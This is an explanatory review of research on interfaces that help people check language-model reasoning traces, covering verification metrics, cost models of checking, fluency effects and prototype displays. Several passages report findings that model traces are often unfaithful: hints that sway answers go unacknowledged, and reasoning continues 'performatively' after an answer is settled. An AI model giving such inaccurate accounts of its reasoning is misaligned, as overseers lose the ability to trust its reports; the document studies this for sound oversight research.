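# Interface designs that help users verify the reasoning of language models

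## Reasoning traces, their displays and the measurement of verification

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many such models to write intermediate text before they give a final answer. These are called reasoning models, and the intermediate text is called a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought in older papers. For example, a model given a multiple-choice question about a difficult integral may first write several pages in which it picks a method, applies it, rechecks a step, starts over and compares its result with the answer choices. Chat products show some version of this text to users, who can use it to decide whether to believe the answer.

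Verification means deciding on good grounds whether to accept a model's reasoning. A designer can present the same reasoning trace as unbroken text, a numbered list, a diagram or a short summary, and can add warnings or questions for the reader. Research on these displays is mostly in human-computer interaction. Its most precise measures come from the psychology of perception, where experimenters have long had to separate people's ability to detect a difference from their tendency to report one.

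### Why traces run to thousands of words

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain the mechanism in *State over Tokens* with a whiteboard analogy. You are in a room with a problem written on the board. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in, and in each interval you can read the board and add one word. You can still solve a long problem if you leave on the board whatever you will need after the reset, such as a partial sum, a conclusion, or an abbreviation that only you understand. A language model works under the same constraint. In each round it reads the whole text so far, S, computes one new token, M(S), and appends it. The next round starts from S followed by M(S), and no other information carries over.

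Each round also allows only a limited amount of computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model therefore cannot search for as long as a problem requires within a single round, because it cannot take a step, look at the result and decide whether to go on. It can do this if it writes its steps down. The trace can then grow with the difficulty of the problem, and the text is structured like a search, including dead ends.

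Researchers call changes of direction in that search backtracking. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) defines a backtrack as a local reconsideration, in which the model retracts a tentative conclusion, revisits an assumption, redoes a derivation or switches to another approach. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), typical markers include "wait", "let me check" and "alternatively".

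Reasoning traces can be very long. *The Shape of Overthinking* treats cut-offs of 2,000 to 8,000 words as shallow on competition mathematics. Even counting can produce long traces. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that, once the material exceeded what a model could handle, the median trace was about 2,100 tokens for correct counts and about 2,700 for wrong ones. When the model returned no number, the median was about 6,400 tokens, and nearly all of those traces had reached the token limit.

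Length and revision carry some information. *The Shape of Overthinking* examined 6,000 traces that one mid-sized model wrote for 60 competition problems and found more revision in those that ended in a wrong answer. It found the same tendency in 11 other pairings of model and dataset. But a reader can learn very little from a single "wait". In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps matter by restarting a model many times from each point in its trace and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, they found two self-checks with nearly identical wording. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Steps with a clear effect made up around 2% of the total in the small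 model they studied most closely, and a smaller share in its longer "thinking" mode, where a trace could exceed a thousand steps. Language models did poorly at picking out those steps from the text alone. The study did not include human readers, but it gives little reason to expect that a person could find the important steps by skimming.

### The trace and its substitutes

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from its representation, the form in which a user sees it. The user may see the raw trace, a rearrangement of it, or a different text altogether. An example from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) illustrates the differences. The problem is to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, given four options, and the model correctly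 answers π²/4 − 2.

The raw trace comes from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose traces are public. It first states, with a question mark, a symmetry trick that removes the exponential. A derivation follows, then a question about whether the trick always holds, then a second derivation. The next steps are integrating by parts and matching the result to option A. The trace ends with another check of the trick's conditions and remarks on how to format the answer.

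A trace summary is a shorter text derived from the trace, usually by another model. When told to summarize the trace in under 250 words, GPT-4o-mini kept the trick and the result but replaced the integration by parts with a statement that the necessary calculations give π²/4 − 2. A reader who suspects an error in the integration can't find it in the summary because the steps are missing. Display fidelity is how well such a version preserves the trace, including its errors. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries.

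To write a post-hoc explanation, DeepSeek V3 received the question and the finished answer, but not the trace, and was told to explain why the answer is correct. It produced a tidy derivation that included every integration step and, for this problem, is easier to check than the trace. But the instruction would have been the same if the answer had been wrong. The model also wrote a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. Because the solution contained no mistakes, the model could list only possible errors as reasons against the answer, such as a sign error in one integral that would lead to option B.

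### What a reader can establish

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace records how the model arrived at its answer, and several recent results show that it varies a great deal. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Among 12 models with publicly available weights, the lowest rate at which traces acknowledged the hint in those cases was 39.7% and the highest was 89.9%. The exact figures are uncertain, because in earlier work by Young, three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

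A model can also continue its trace after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through the trace. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer long before a second language model could tell from the text that the first had settled on one. Stopping as soon as the classifier was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% at similar accuracy. The reduction was 30% on graduate-level science questions, where more of the trace seems to have contributed to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports the same kind of continuation in nine smaller models. A long trace is therefore poor evidence that the answer required deliberation.

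Readers can still check whether a trace is valid, which is a more modest task but enough for many purposes. Nwadike and colleagues separate validity from faithfulness. A trace is valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. A reader can test this without any knowledge of the model's internals. If every step of the integration holds, the value is right, whatever caused the model to produce it. If an argument rests on outside facts, the reader has to check those too. This kind of checking cannot reveal an influence that the text omits. For example, a model's argument about a job applicant may be flawless even if the applicant's surname swayed its recommendation.

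A trace can also contain a false step and still reach the correct answer, either because no later step depends on it or because the model corrects it later. Readers of a raw trace therefore have to work out whether an error affects the answer. Experimenters have to decide whether to ask participants to judge the answer or the reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct, whereas Lim and colleagues asked in which step, if any, the reasoning went wrong.

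### The main families of design

The simplest display is collapsible text, which hides the trace under a heading until the reader opens it. Step layouts split the trace into steps, sometimes preceded by a plan or a list of subproblems. Trees and graphs show the dependencies between steps or the branches that the model tried and dropped. Highlights colour words or passages, such as the evidence for a claim or a step about which the model is uncertain. Flags mark a step as doubtful when a step verifier, an automated checker, judges it faulty. Critiques add a written objection. Forced reflection, or cognitive forcing, makes users think or commit to their own judgment before they can accept the model's answer.

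Designers can combine these structures with one another and with the summaries and two-sided texts described above. Many of the structures began as methods for making models reason. Lim and colleagues list 25 such methods, which use chains, plans, trees, graphs and templates, and the inventors of nearly all of them judged success by the accuracy of the model's answers. A structure that helps a model solve a problem may not help a person find a mistake in the solution, and testing whether it does requires different measurements.

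### Measures of checking

When a person must accept or reject each of a series of answers, some right and some wrong, the detection rate is the share of wrong answers the person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers the person rejects. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, so its rate is one minus the detection rate. Underreliance means rejecting right answers, so its rate is the false-alarm rate. Appropriate reliance requires both rates to be low.

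The detection rate and the false alarm rate have to be considered together, because a user can get a perfect detection rate by rejecting every answer and avoid all false alarms by accepting every answer. Experimenters also have to include enough wrong answers. With a nearly perfect model, people who accept everything would look like excellent judges, so Palod and colleagues made four of the eight answers each participant saw wrong.

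In error localisation, people judge whether a trace is correct and name the step where any error occurs. Their answers show whether they rejected a trace because they found the fault or because they were generally suspicious. Experimenters need to know where the fault is to score these answers, so they often use injected errors, which are mistakes they put into a correct trace themselves. Lim and colleagues placed a single error in each altered trace, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and checked every one by hand. Their participants could select a step, "no error" or "I cannot determine". Injected errors make the task less realistic, because they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make. The unaltered traces in the study also averaged fewer than four steps, so a guess would often hit the right one. In a trace of several hundred steps, a guess would almost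 never be right, and a tired reader would almost never find the error.

Signal detection theory combines detections and false alarms in a way that separates ability from inclination. It assumes that each answer gives the user some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong answers give more of this evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the user rejects whatever lies above some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in units of their spread. With the formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, and with rejection as the response of interest,

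d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The formulas assume that the two distributions have equal spread. Under that assumption, a user with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers decides correctly 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and 84% of the time at a d′ of 2.

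The second quantity, c, gives the location of the threshold. It measures acceptance bias, the tendency to accept or reject answers regardless of whether they are right. A positive value means that the user is reluctant to reject answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reverses the usage above by counting the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm, which flips the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. It also counts only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the machine's, because agreement is no evidence of reliance when the two already agreed.

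### An invented example

Suppose users see 20 answers, 10 of them wrong. With display A they reject 8 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. With display B they reject 7 of the wrong answers and 1 of the right ones.

| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate (underreliance) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Overreliance | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Correct decisions | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
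| Wrong answers among those accepted | 2 of 7 | 3 of 12 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.84 | 1.81 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.42 (leans to reject) | 0.38 (leans to accept) |

For display A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.84. For display B, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.81. A paper that reported only the share of errors caught would recommend display A. But users of display A caught more errors mostly because they were more suspicious of all answers, and they rejected half of the good ones. Users of display B were far better at telling good answers from bad ones.

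The difference matters because it is easy to make users more suspicious. A warning at the top of the screen may be enough to move the threshold. If users of display B became suspicious enough to catch 80% of the wrong answers too, then under the model behind d′ they would reject about 17% of the right ones, compared with 50% for display A. A warning label could not give users of display A the same result, because they would need better evidence about each answer.

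Display A, as people actually used it, would still be the better choice if a missed error did more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection, because it let through one fewer wrong answer and rejected four more right ones. That threshold depends on how often the model errs. If the rates for both displays stayed the same but only 10 answers in 100 were wrong, display A would miss 2 errors and reject 45 right answers, while display B would miss 3 and reject 9. A missed error would then have to do more than 36 times as much harm for display A to be better. The "false trust" of Palod and colleagues, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also depends on the model's error rate, so figures from studies with different mixes of right and wrong answers are not directly comparable.

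Twenty answers are also too few for a reliable comparison, since one more false alarm with display B would lower its d′ from 1.81 to 1.37. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite, and researchers usually correct for this by adding half a case to the numerator and one to the denominator, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. With that correction the two displays score 0.75 and 1.57. Display B still scores higher, but a d′ based on a few judgments from one person deserves little weight, and experiments need many people or many answers before a difference means much.

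### Confidence, trust and satisfaction

Users' confidence in accepting or rejecting answers is well calibrated if it matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the judgments they feel 80% sure of should be correct. If the users in the example felt 90% sure of every decision, they would be overconfident by 25 percentage points with display A, where they were right 65% of the time, and by 10 points with display B. To calculate this, experimenters have to ask users for probabilities. Palod and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, which can show whether people feel surer when they are right, but a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to a specific probability of being correct.

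Users need discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration. Someone who says "65% sure" every time with display A is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any single answer. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a version of this problem. According to Palod and colleagues, showing confidence scores brought users' trust into line with the system's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because users could not tell right outputs from wrong ones within a given band of confidence.

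Many studies ask people how much they trust the system, how helpful an explanation was or which display they liked best. These ratings are quick to collect and predict whether people will want to use the display, but they are poor evidence of verification. A general trust rating combines right and wrong answers into a single number, so it rises whenever a display makes everything more believable. At best it tracks acceptance bias. It can't measure discrimination, which depends on the difference between how people treat right answers and how they treat wrong ones.

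Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text they saw had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the post-hoc explanations, which a different model had written without seeing the trace, and for 56.5% of the raw traces. When they found a trace helpful, they judged the answer to be correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. They gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer. Whatever the reason for the ratings, a designer who used them to choose displays would have chosen the wrong ones.

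Ratings of how well a display supports checking can also mislead. In the study by Lim and colleagues, 13 of 50 participants named a layout that splits the problem into subproblems as the best for locating errors, more than chose any other. People using it did find the faulty step in 90.5% of the altered traces, but they also reported errors in 20.8% of the sound ones. That was the highest false-alarm rate of the six formats, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step text. Each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and altered traces, so the gap reflects only a handful of people. Still, the gap did not show in the votes, and people who see an error that isn't there have no way of noticing their mistake and rating the display lower for it.

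## Theoretical reasons why a display may help checking or only persuade

### Checking as a choice

Checking takes time, and most answers from a good model are right, so users often have a reason to skip it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) build on this observation in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose, mostly without noticing, between engaging with a task and relying on the AI, and that they weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the machine's suggestion. In their theory, a display reduces overreliance if it makes engaging with the task easy enough.

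They present the theory in words, but a short inequality captures the main idea. A user should check an answer when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking finds the error if there is one, L is the loss the user avoids by finding it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a model errs in 5% of its answers, a careful reader finds 60% of the errors, and each error found saves 20 minutes of later trouble. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds, so reading a trace for three minutes is not worthwhile. If a better display allows the same check in half a minute, checking saves an average of six seconds per answer.

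If the next model errs in 2% of its answers, the expected benefit falls to about 14 seconds, and the half-minute check is no longer worthwhile, even though the display is as good as before. A half-minute check is worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 4%, and a three-minute check only if it is above 25%.

A display can also change q. If a summary takes half a minute to read but omits most of the steps where errors occur, q might fall to 0.1, and the benefit would be six seconds. The inequality also leaves out false alarms. Suppose each one causes five minutes of needless rework. At the 20.8% false-alarm rate that Lim and colleagues measured for the subproblem layout, users would lose about 59 seconds per answer to false alarms, more than the 36 seconds they gain by checking. At the 7.7% rate they measured for plain text, users would lose about 22 seconds.

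Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had already derived a similar rule in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) for a user who can either accept a recommendation or solve the task alone. A correct decision adds 1 point, a mistake subtracts β, and solving the task subtracts λ. A user who never makes mistakes should accept when the AI's confidence is at least 1 − λ/(1 + β), which is 75% if λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Equivalently, the user should solve the task when p × (1 + β) > λ, which is the inequality above with q equal to 1. The model doesn't cover displays that make checking easier, because its user can check an answer only by redoing the task.

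### Tests of the theory with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path in colour. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

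The coloured path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are hard to solve alone. It made no difference in small mazes, as the theory predicts, because solving a small maze is about as easy as following the path. Participants who saw written directions ("left, up, right") instead of the coloured path overrelied about as much as those who saw no explanation. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

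One prediction failed. In mazes of 25 by 25 squares, the coloured path did not clearly reduce overreliance, although the estimate was in the expected direction. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but the theory can fit almost any result if researchers decide afterwards which tasks count as hard. To test it, they have to measure the effort of checking first, for example by timing people, and then see whether it predicts overreliance. If much faster checking or large bonuses left overreliance unchanged, that would be evidence against the theory.

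The last study also measured how much pay people would give up to see the coloured path. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in the medium mazes than in the small ones, so they valued the path more where it had not clearly helped them reject wrong answers. Willingness to pay therefore has the same weakness as the ratings in the previous section.

Mazes are also an unusually favourable case for checking. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible mark of the error, one in five suggestions was wrong, and participants had practised with immediate feedback. In a reasoning trace, the error may be a single plausible sentence, and most users never find out how often they accepted a wrong answer.

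### What happens when errors become rare

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends the model to users who decide how long to check. The chance of finding an error rises with checking time, with diminishing returns, and finding one takes κ minutes on average. For short checks, each minute finds a share 1/κ of the errors. If a fraction p of answers contain an error and catching one saves L minutes, each minute of checking saves pL/κ minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile only if p is greater than κ/L. If κ is 5 minutes and a caught error saves 590 minutes, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%.

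Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(pL/κ), which is about 12 minutes if the model errs in 10% of its drafts and less than a minute if it errs in 1%. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an undetected error. A more accurate model therefore saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate until its error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops. But a display that halves κ halves the share of errors that get through. Designers therefore have a reason to work on checking even as models improve, and an experiment could refute these predictions.

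All of this assumes that users know p. In Lijo's example, users who think the model errs a tenth as often as it does save about 12 minutes of checking per task, but the errors they miss leave them 33.5 minutes worse off overall. If they overestimate the error rate tenfold, they lose only 7 minutes. A display that makes an answer look more reliable than it is can do this harm without hiding anything, because the user never starts to check. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When given a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

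The true error rate is hard to learn because users discover errors mainly by checking. To be 95% confident that a model errs in no more than 0.85% of its drafts, a user would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar theoretical result by De Véricourt and Gurkan, that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

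Employers can't easily pay people to stay alert either. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of sustaining any checking effort grows without limit as the AI improves. By the inequality, a check is ten times less likely to earn a reward when p falls from 5% to 0.5%, so the reward has to be ten times larger.

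People may also become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises work by Wolfe and colleagues, who had people search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses such results as shifts of criterion, which this report calls acceptance bias. The same numbers may not hold for people reading arguments, but if the effect carries over, q falls along with p, and the benefit of checking shrinks faster than the error rate.

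### The argument from verifiability

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's answer. By help, they mean that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. A user who cannot tell whether a recommendation is right can trust the AI every time or ignore it every time, and neither policy beats the better of the two working alone. If an explanation allows a quick check, the user can accept the answers that pass and work only on the rest. But most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for instance by listing the factors it weighed, and a user can know all of that and still not know whether the answer is right.

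Their model case is again a maze, where checking a path is much faster than finding one. When checking is this easy, even an inaccurate AI can be useful. In their example, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly works with an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, the pair gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% correct.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain and three were ambiguous, because the AI's answer and confidence score produced a similar gain without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. In a proper test, other people would rate how easy each explanation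 is to check, or time how long checking takes, before anyone knows the outcome. The argument would fail if explanations that people can't use for checking regularly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, or if easily checked explanations regularly didn't.

A later result fits this theory well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help for people judging factual claims in cases where the AI had low confidence. Showing only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgment was correct and did not reduce it when the judgment was wrong.

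The argument has several limits, most of which Fok and Weld point out. Verification can be one-sided, since a proposed path that crosses a wall is clearly wrong but doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Comparisons are harder to verify. To check which of three exits is nearest, the user would need to see the shortest path to each. An answer may also be right even though its explanation is wrong, and the user then either rejects a correct answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. Users also need enough knowledge to recognise a valid step. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation can show whether the answer is right at the time of the decision.

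For a single decision, Fok and Weld accept an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that misrepresents how the AI found its answer, if the reader can use it to check the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) goes further and does not assume that the model is honest. It gives conditions under which a user with limited time can safely decide on a claim by questioning the model and checking the details it supplies. Each check has to be easy enough for the user to do reliably, and how reliably people do this has not yet been measured.

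A mathematical derivation in a reasoning trace meets Fok and Weld's standard in principle, but it can be too long to verify in practice. Suppose a trace has a 20% chance of containing one false step, and a reader checks two steps and finds them sound. The chance of an error falls to about 11% if the trace has four steps, but only to 19.8% if it has 200. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) studies this problem in long AI-written documents and examines how much a reader must check before a passed spot check justifies trust in the whole text.

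Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is based on the outcome of each decision. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The user in the first example also had good reason to skip a three-minute check, and will accept some wrong answers as a result. Experimenters will count accepting them as overreliance. A high rate of overreliance therefore doesn't show that users were careless, and a display that lowers the rate can still waste their time.

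### Cognitive load and progressive disclosure

Cognitive load theory comes from research on teaching and is based on the limits of working memory. A reader who has to remember an assumption from the first page while working through an equation on the fourth has less attention left to judge whether the equation is right. Designers can remove the effort of searching, scrolling and remembering, though not the difficulty of the problem itself. The theory therefore supports using numbered steps, headings, and premises placed next to the conclusions that depend on them. In the inequality, these features should lower c and raise q, most of all in long traces.

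Progressive disclosure means showing a simple version first and the details on request. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) recommends it on the basis of two studies. Users expected a system that gave continuous feedback on its workings to perform better than a less transparent one, but they changed their minds after using it, perhaps because the feedback distracted them. The paper suggests that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even though it "hides potential system errors". Simplified feedback can make sense for someone learning to use a system, but the errors it hides are what matter most to someone deciding whether an answer is right.

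How much this matters depends on when people open the details. Suppose all errors are in the hidden part, and users open it one time in ten and then find 60% of the errors. They would find 6% overall, and the display's expected benefit in the earlier example would fall from 36 seconds to under 4. Hiding detail works better if the short version gives users a reason to open the right part, such as a mark on a doubtful step. The load account would be wrong about verification if structured layouts with the same content made reading easier but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

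### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which people take in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true and that they have understood it, although it can come from clear print, familiar wording or repetition. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so the smoothness of their text is a poor guide to its accuracy.

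If a display makes right and wrong answers equally easy to read, fluency should change acceptance bias but not discrimination. In the invented example, users of display B rejected 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a smoother layout raises their threshold for rejecting an answer by half a unit on the d′ scale, they will reject only 51% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones, while their d′ stays at 1.81.

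Readers could get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones if editing removes useful signs of trouble. *The Shape of Overthinking* found more revision in traces that ended in wrong answers, and a summary that replaces the hesitation with a confident paragraph hides that clue. Fluency can also inflate readers' confidence in their own judgment. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, consider this a plausible reason why users of reasoning traces overestimated their performance. The fluency account would be of little use to designers if smoother wording and layout changed neither readers' confidence nor their acceptance of wrong answers.

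### Opposite predictions for the same layout

Suppose a designer divides a long derivation into numbered steps with headings and folds away the routine algebra. Readers should find the result easier to follow, but the two accounts disagree about whether this will help them check the reasoning or only make them more likely to accept it.

| Effect of the tidy layout | If the main effect is lower load | If the main effect is fluency |
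|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter |
| Confidence | Higher | Higher |
| Right answers rejected | Fewer | Fewer |
| Wrong answers rejected | More | Fewer |
| Discrimination, d′ | Higher | Unchanged or lower |

A study that measured only speed, confidence and the acceptance of right answers could not distinguish the effects of load from those of fluency. Ideally, experimenters would vary structure and polish separately, for example by comparing numbered steps in clumsy wording with smooth prose in one block, keeping the argument and its errors the same. If load matters more, readers should be better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they see the clumsy steps. If fluency matters more, they should accept more of the wrong answers in smooth prose.

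*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports ambiguous results. It tested a display for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The load account wrongly predicts a gain in accuracy, while a simple fluency account predicts that people would miss more errors. The two effects may have cancelled out, or people may have used the effort they saved to finish sooner instead of checking more.

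The high false-alarm rate that Lim and colleagues found for the subproblem layout is a problem for both accounts, which predict that a tidy layout will lead people to reject fewer right answers. One possible reason is that readers judge each visible step separately. If a reader wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, for example, a sound argument of four steps will draw an objection about 8% of the time, and one of 20 steps about 33% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a similar trade-off, in which adding checks lowers the maximum chance of accepting a wrong claim but also lowers the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a right one.

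## Prototypes that divide traces into steps, trees and graphs

A trace does not come with headings or arrows, and because it can run to thousands of words, designers usually have a second language model add them. The reader then relies on both the model that did the reasoning and the one that rearranged it. The load and fluency accounts both rest on the assumption that this rearrangement leaves the argument unchanged.

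### From text to graph

The software first splits the trace into segments. The simplest method is to split at every full stop or line break, which is fast and repeatable but separates a claim from its reason whenever the two are in different sentences. Splitting by topic groups passages about the same subject, even if other passages come between them. Splitting by function separates passages by their role in the argument, such as stating a premise, calculating or rechecking. Designers usually use a language model for these two methods because topic and function depend on meaning. Logs of AI agents are easier to split because they already have a fixed structure. *TraceView* (2026), a viewer for agents that repair software, turns each step of the log into three nodes: the agent's thought, its action and the result.

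Each segment then gets a label, which may be a category, a short title or a one-sentence summary. Labels matter because many readers will read nothing else.

The next task is to infer links between segments. A link can mean that one segment follows another in time, belongs to a larger topic, or depends on an earlier conclusion. Only dependence shows which conclusions support others. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines dependence strictly with a directed acyclic graph (nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop). Each node holds a subquestion, an intermediate answer and references to the evidence for it. An arrow runs from node *i* to node *j* if answering *j* requires the answer from *i*. Errors can therefore spread only along the arrows, so a reader who finds an error knows which later nodes to distrust. An error doesn't affect the final answer if no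 path leads there from the faulty node.

Real traces fit this definition badly. When a model retracts a conclusion and derives it again, a graph without loops must either include two nodes for the same question or leave out the first attempt. Software may also miss dependencies. TraceView's semantic links join nodes only within a step or between neighbouring steps, so no arrow connects a test result to a thought that relies on it ten steps later.

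Finally, the software draws the segments as a tree, graph or timeline, collapses some of them, and links each node to the original text. Readers cannot check the rearrangement without these links.

### Hippo: an editable tree of topics

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype for decisions that depend on the user's circumstances and values, such as where to travel during spring break. DeepSeek R1 writes a trace, and Hippo groups its text by topic, because several paragraphs may deal with the same one. Hippo sends the passages to GPT-4o in small pieces, since models handle long inputs less reliably. GPT-4o adds tags that mark topics and the branches beneath them. For example, "Beach destinations" can become a parent node, with Miami and some less crowded beaches below it.

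With a second prompt, GPT-4o tags passages where the user could supply missing information. If the trace contains a question about the user's budget, for example, the prototype stops expanding the tree at that node and asks the user for the budget. An early version stopped at every node, which required too much of the user's attention. Users also became frustrated when they were asked nearly the same question in different branches, so Pang and colleagues added a filter that removes questions too similar to earlier ones.

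The tree grows depth-first, completing each branch before starting the next. Users can pause its growth and add, rewrite, regenerate or delete nodes. They can also collapse a subtree into a summary. When they ask for the answer, Hippo replaces the original trace with the edited text, and the model writes its response from that. Hovering over a sentence in the response highlights the matching nodes. GPT-4o selects the matches by meaning, and Pang and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the node caused the sentence.

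The tree is of limited use for checking an argument because its lines connect topics to subtopics. A line from "beach destinations" to "Miami" can't be valid or invalid the way a step in a proof can. The highlights are limited too, because a wrong sentence will match a node that contains the same mistake.

Pang and colleagues asked 16 people to use both Hippo and a baseline that showed the trace as ordinary text, which they could also edit. The tasks were personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline who insist on their independence. Afterwards, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7.

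| Mean rating | Baseline | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Layout makes the logic easy to understand | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use it for high-stakes decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
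| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

With nine tests, some p-values can be low by chance. After Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this problem, only the p-values for layout and awareness remain below 0.05. Those two differences are large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for a gain in confidence is weak.

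None of the ratings measures error detection, and the study was unsuited to measuring it because the dilemmas have no correct answer and nobody had planted errors in the traces. According to the abstract, users could "quickly identify and interrupt erroneous generations", but the results only describe people removing text that did not suit them, such as nodes that one participant deleted as generic.

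Seven participants felt more cautious about the final response with Hippo, seven felt less cautious and two were neutral. One of the less cautious participants said that, after working on the reasoning, they trusted the response to align with their feedback. That is a sensible reason to accept personal advice, but a calculation can align with a user's feedback and still be wrong.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because Hippo both used a tree and paused for questions. Participants rarely edited a node without a question to prompt them, and only four added their own experiences or opinions in the baseline. The questions may therefore account for much of the control that participants reported. To find out, Pang and colleagues would have to add the same questions to the plain-text baseline.

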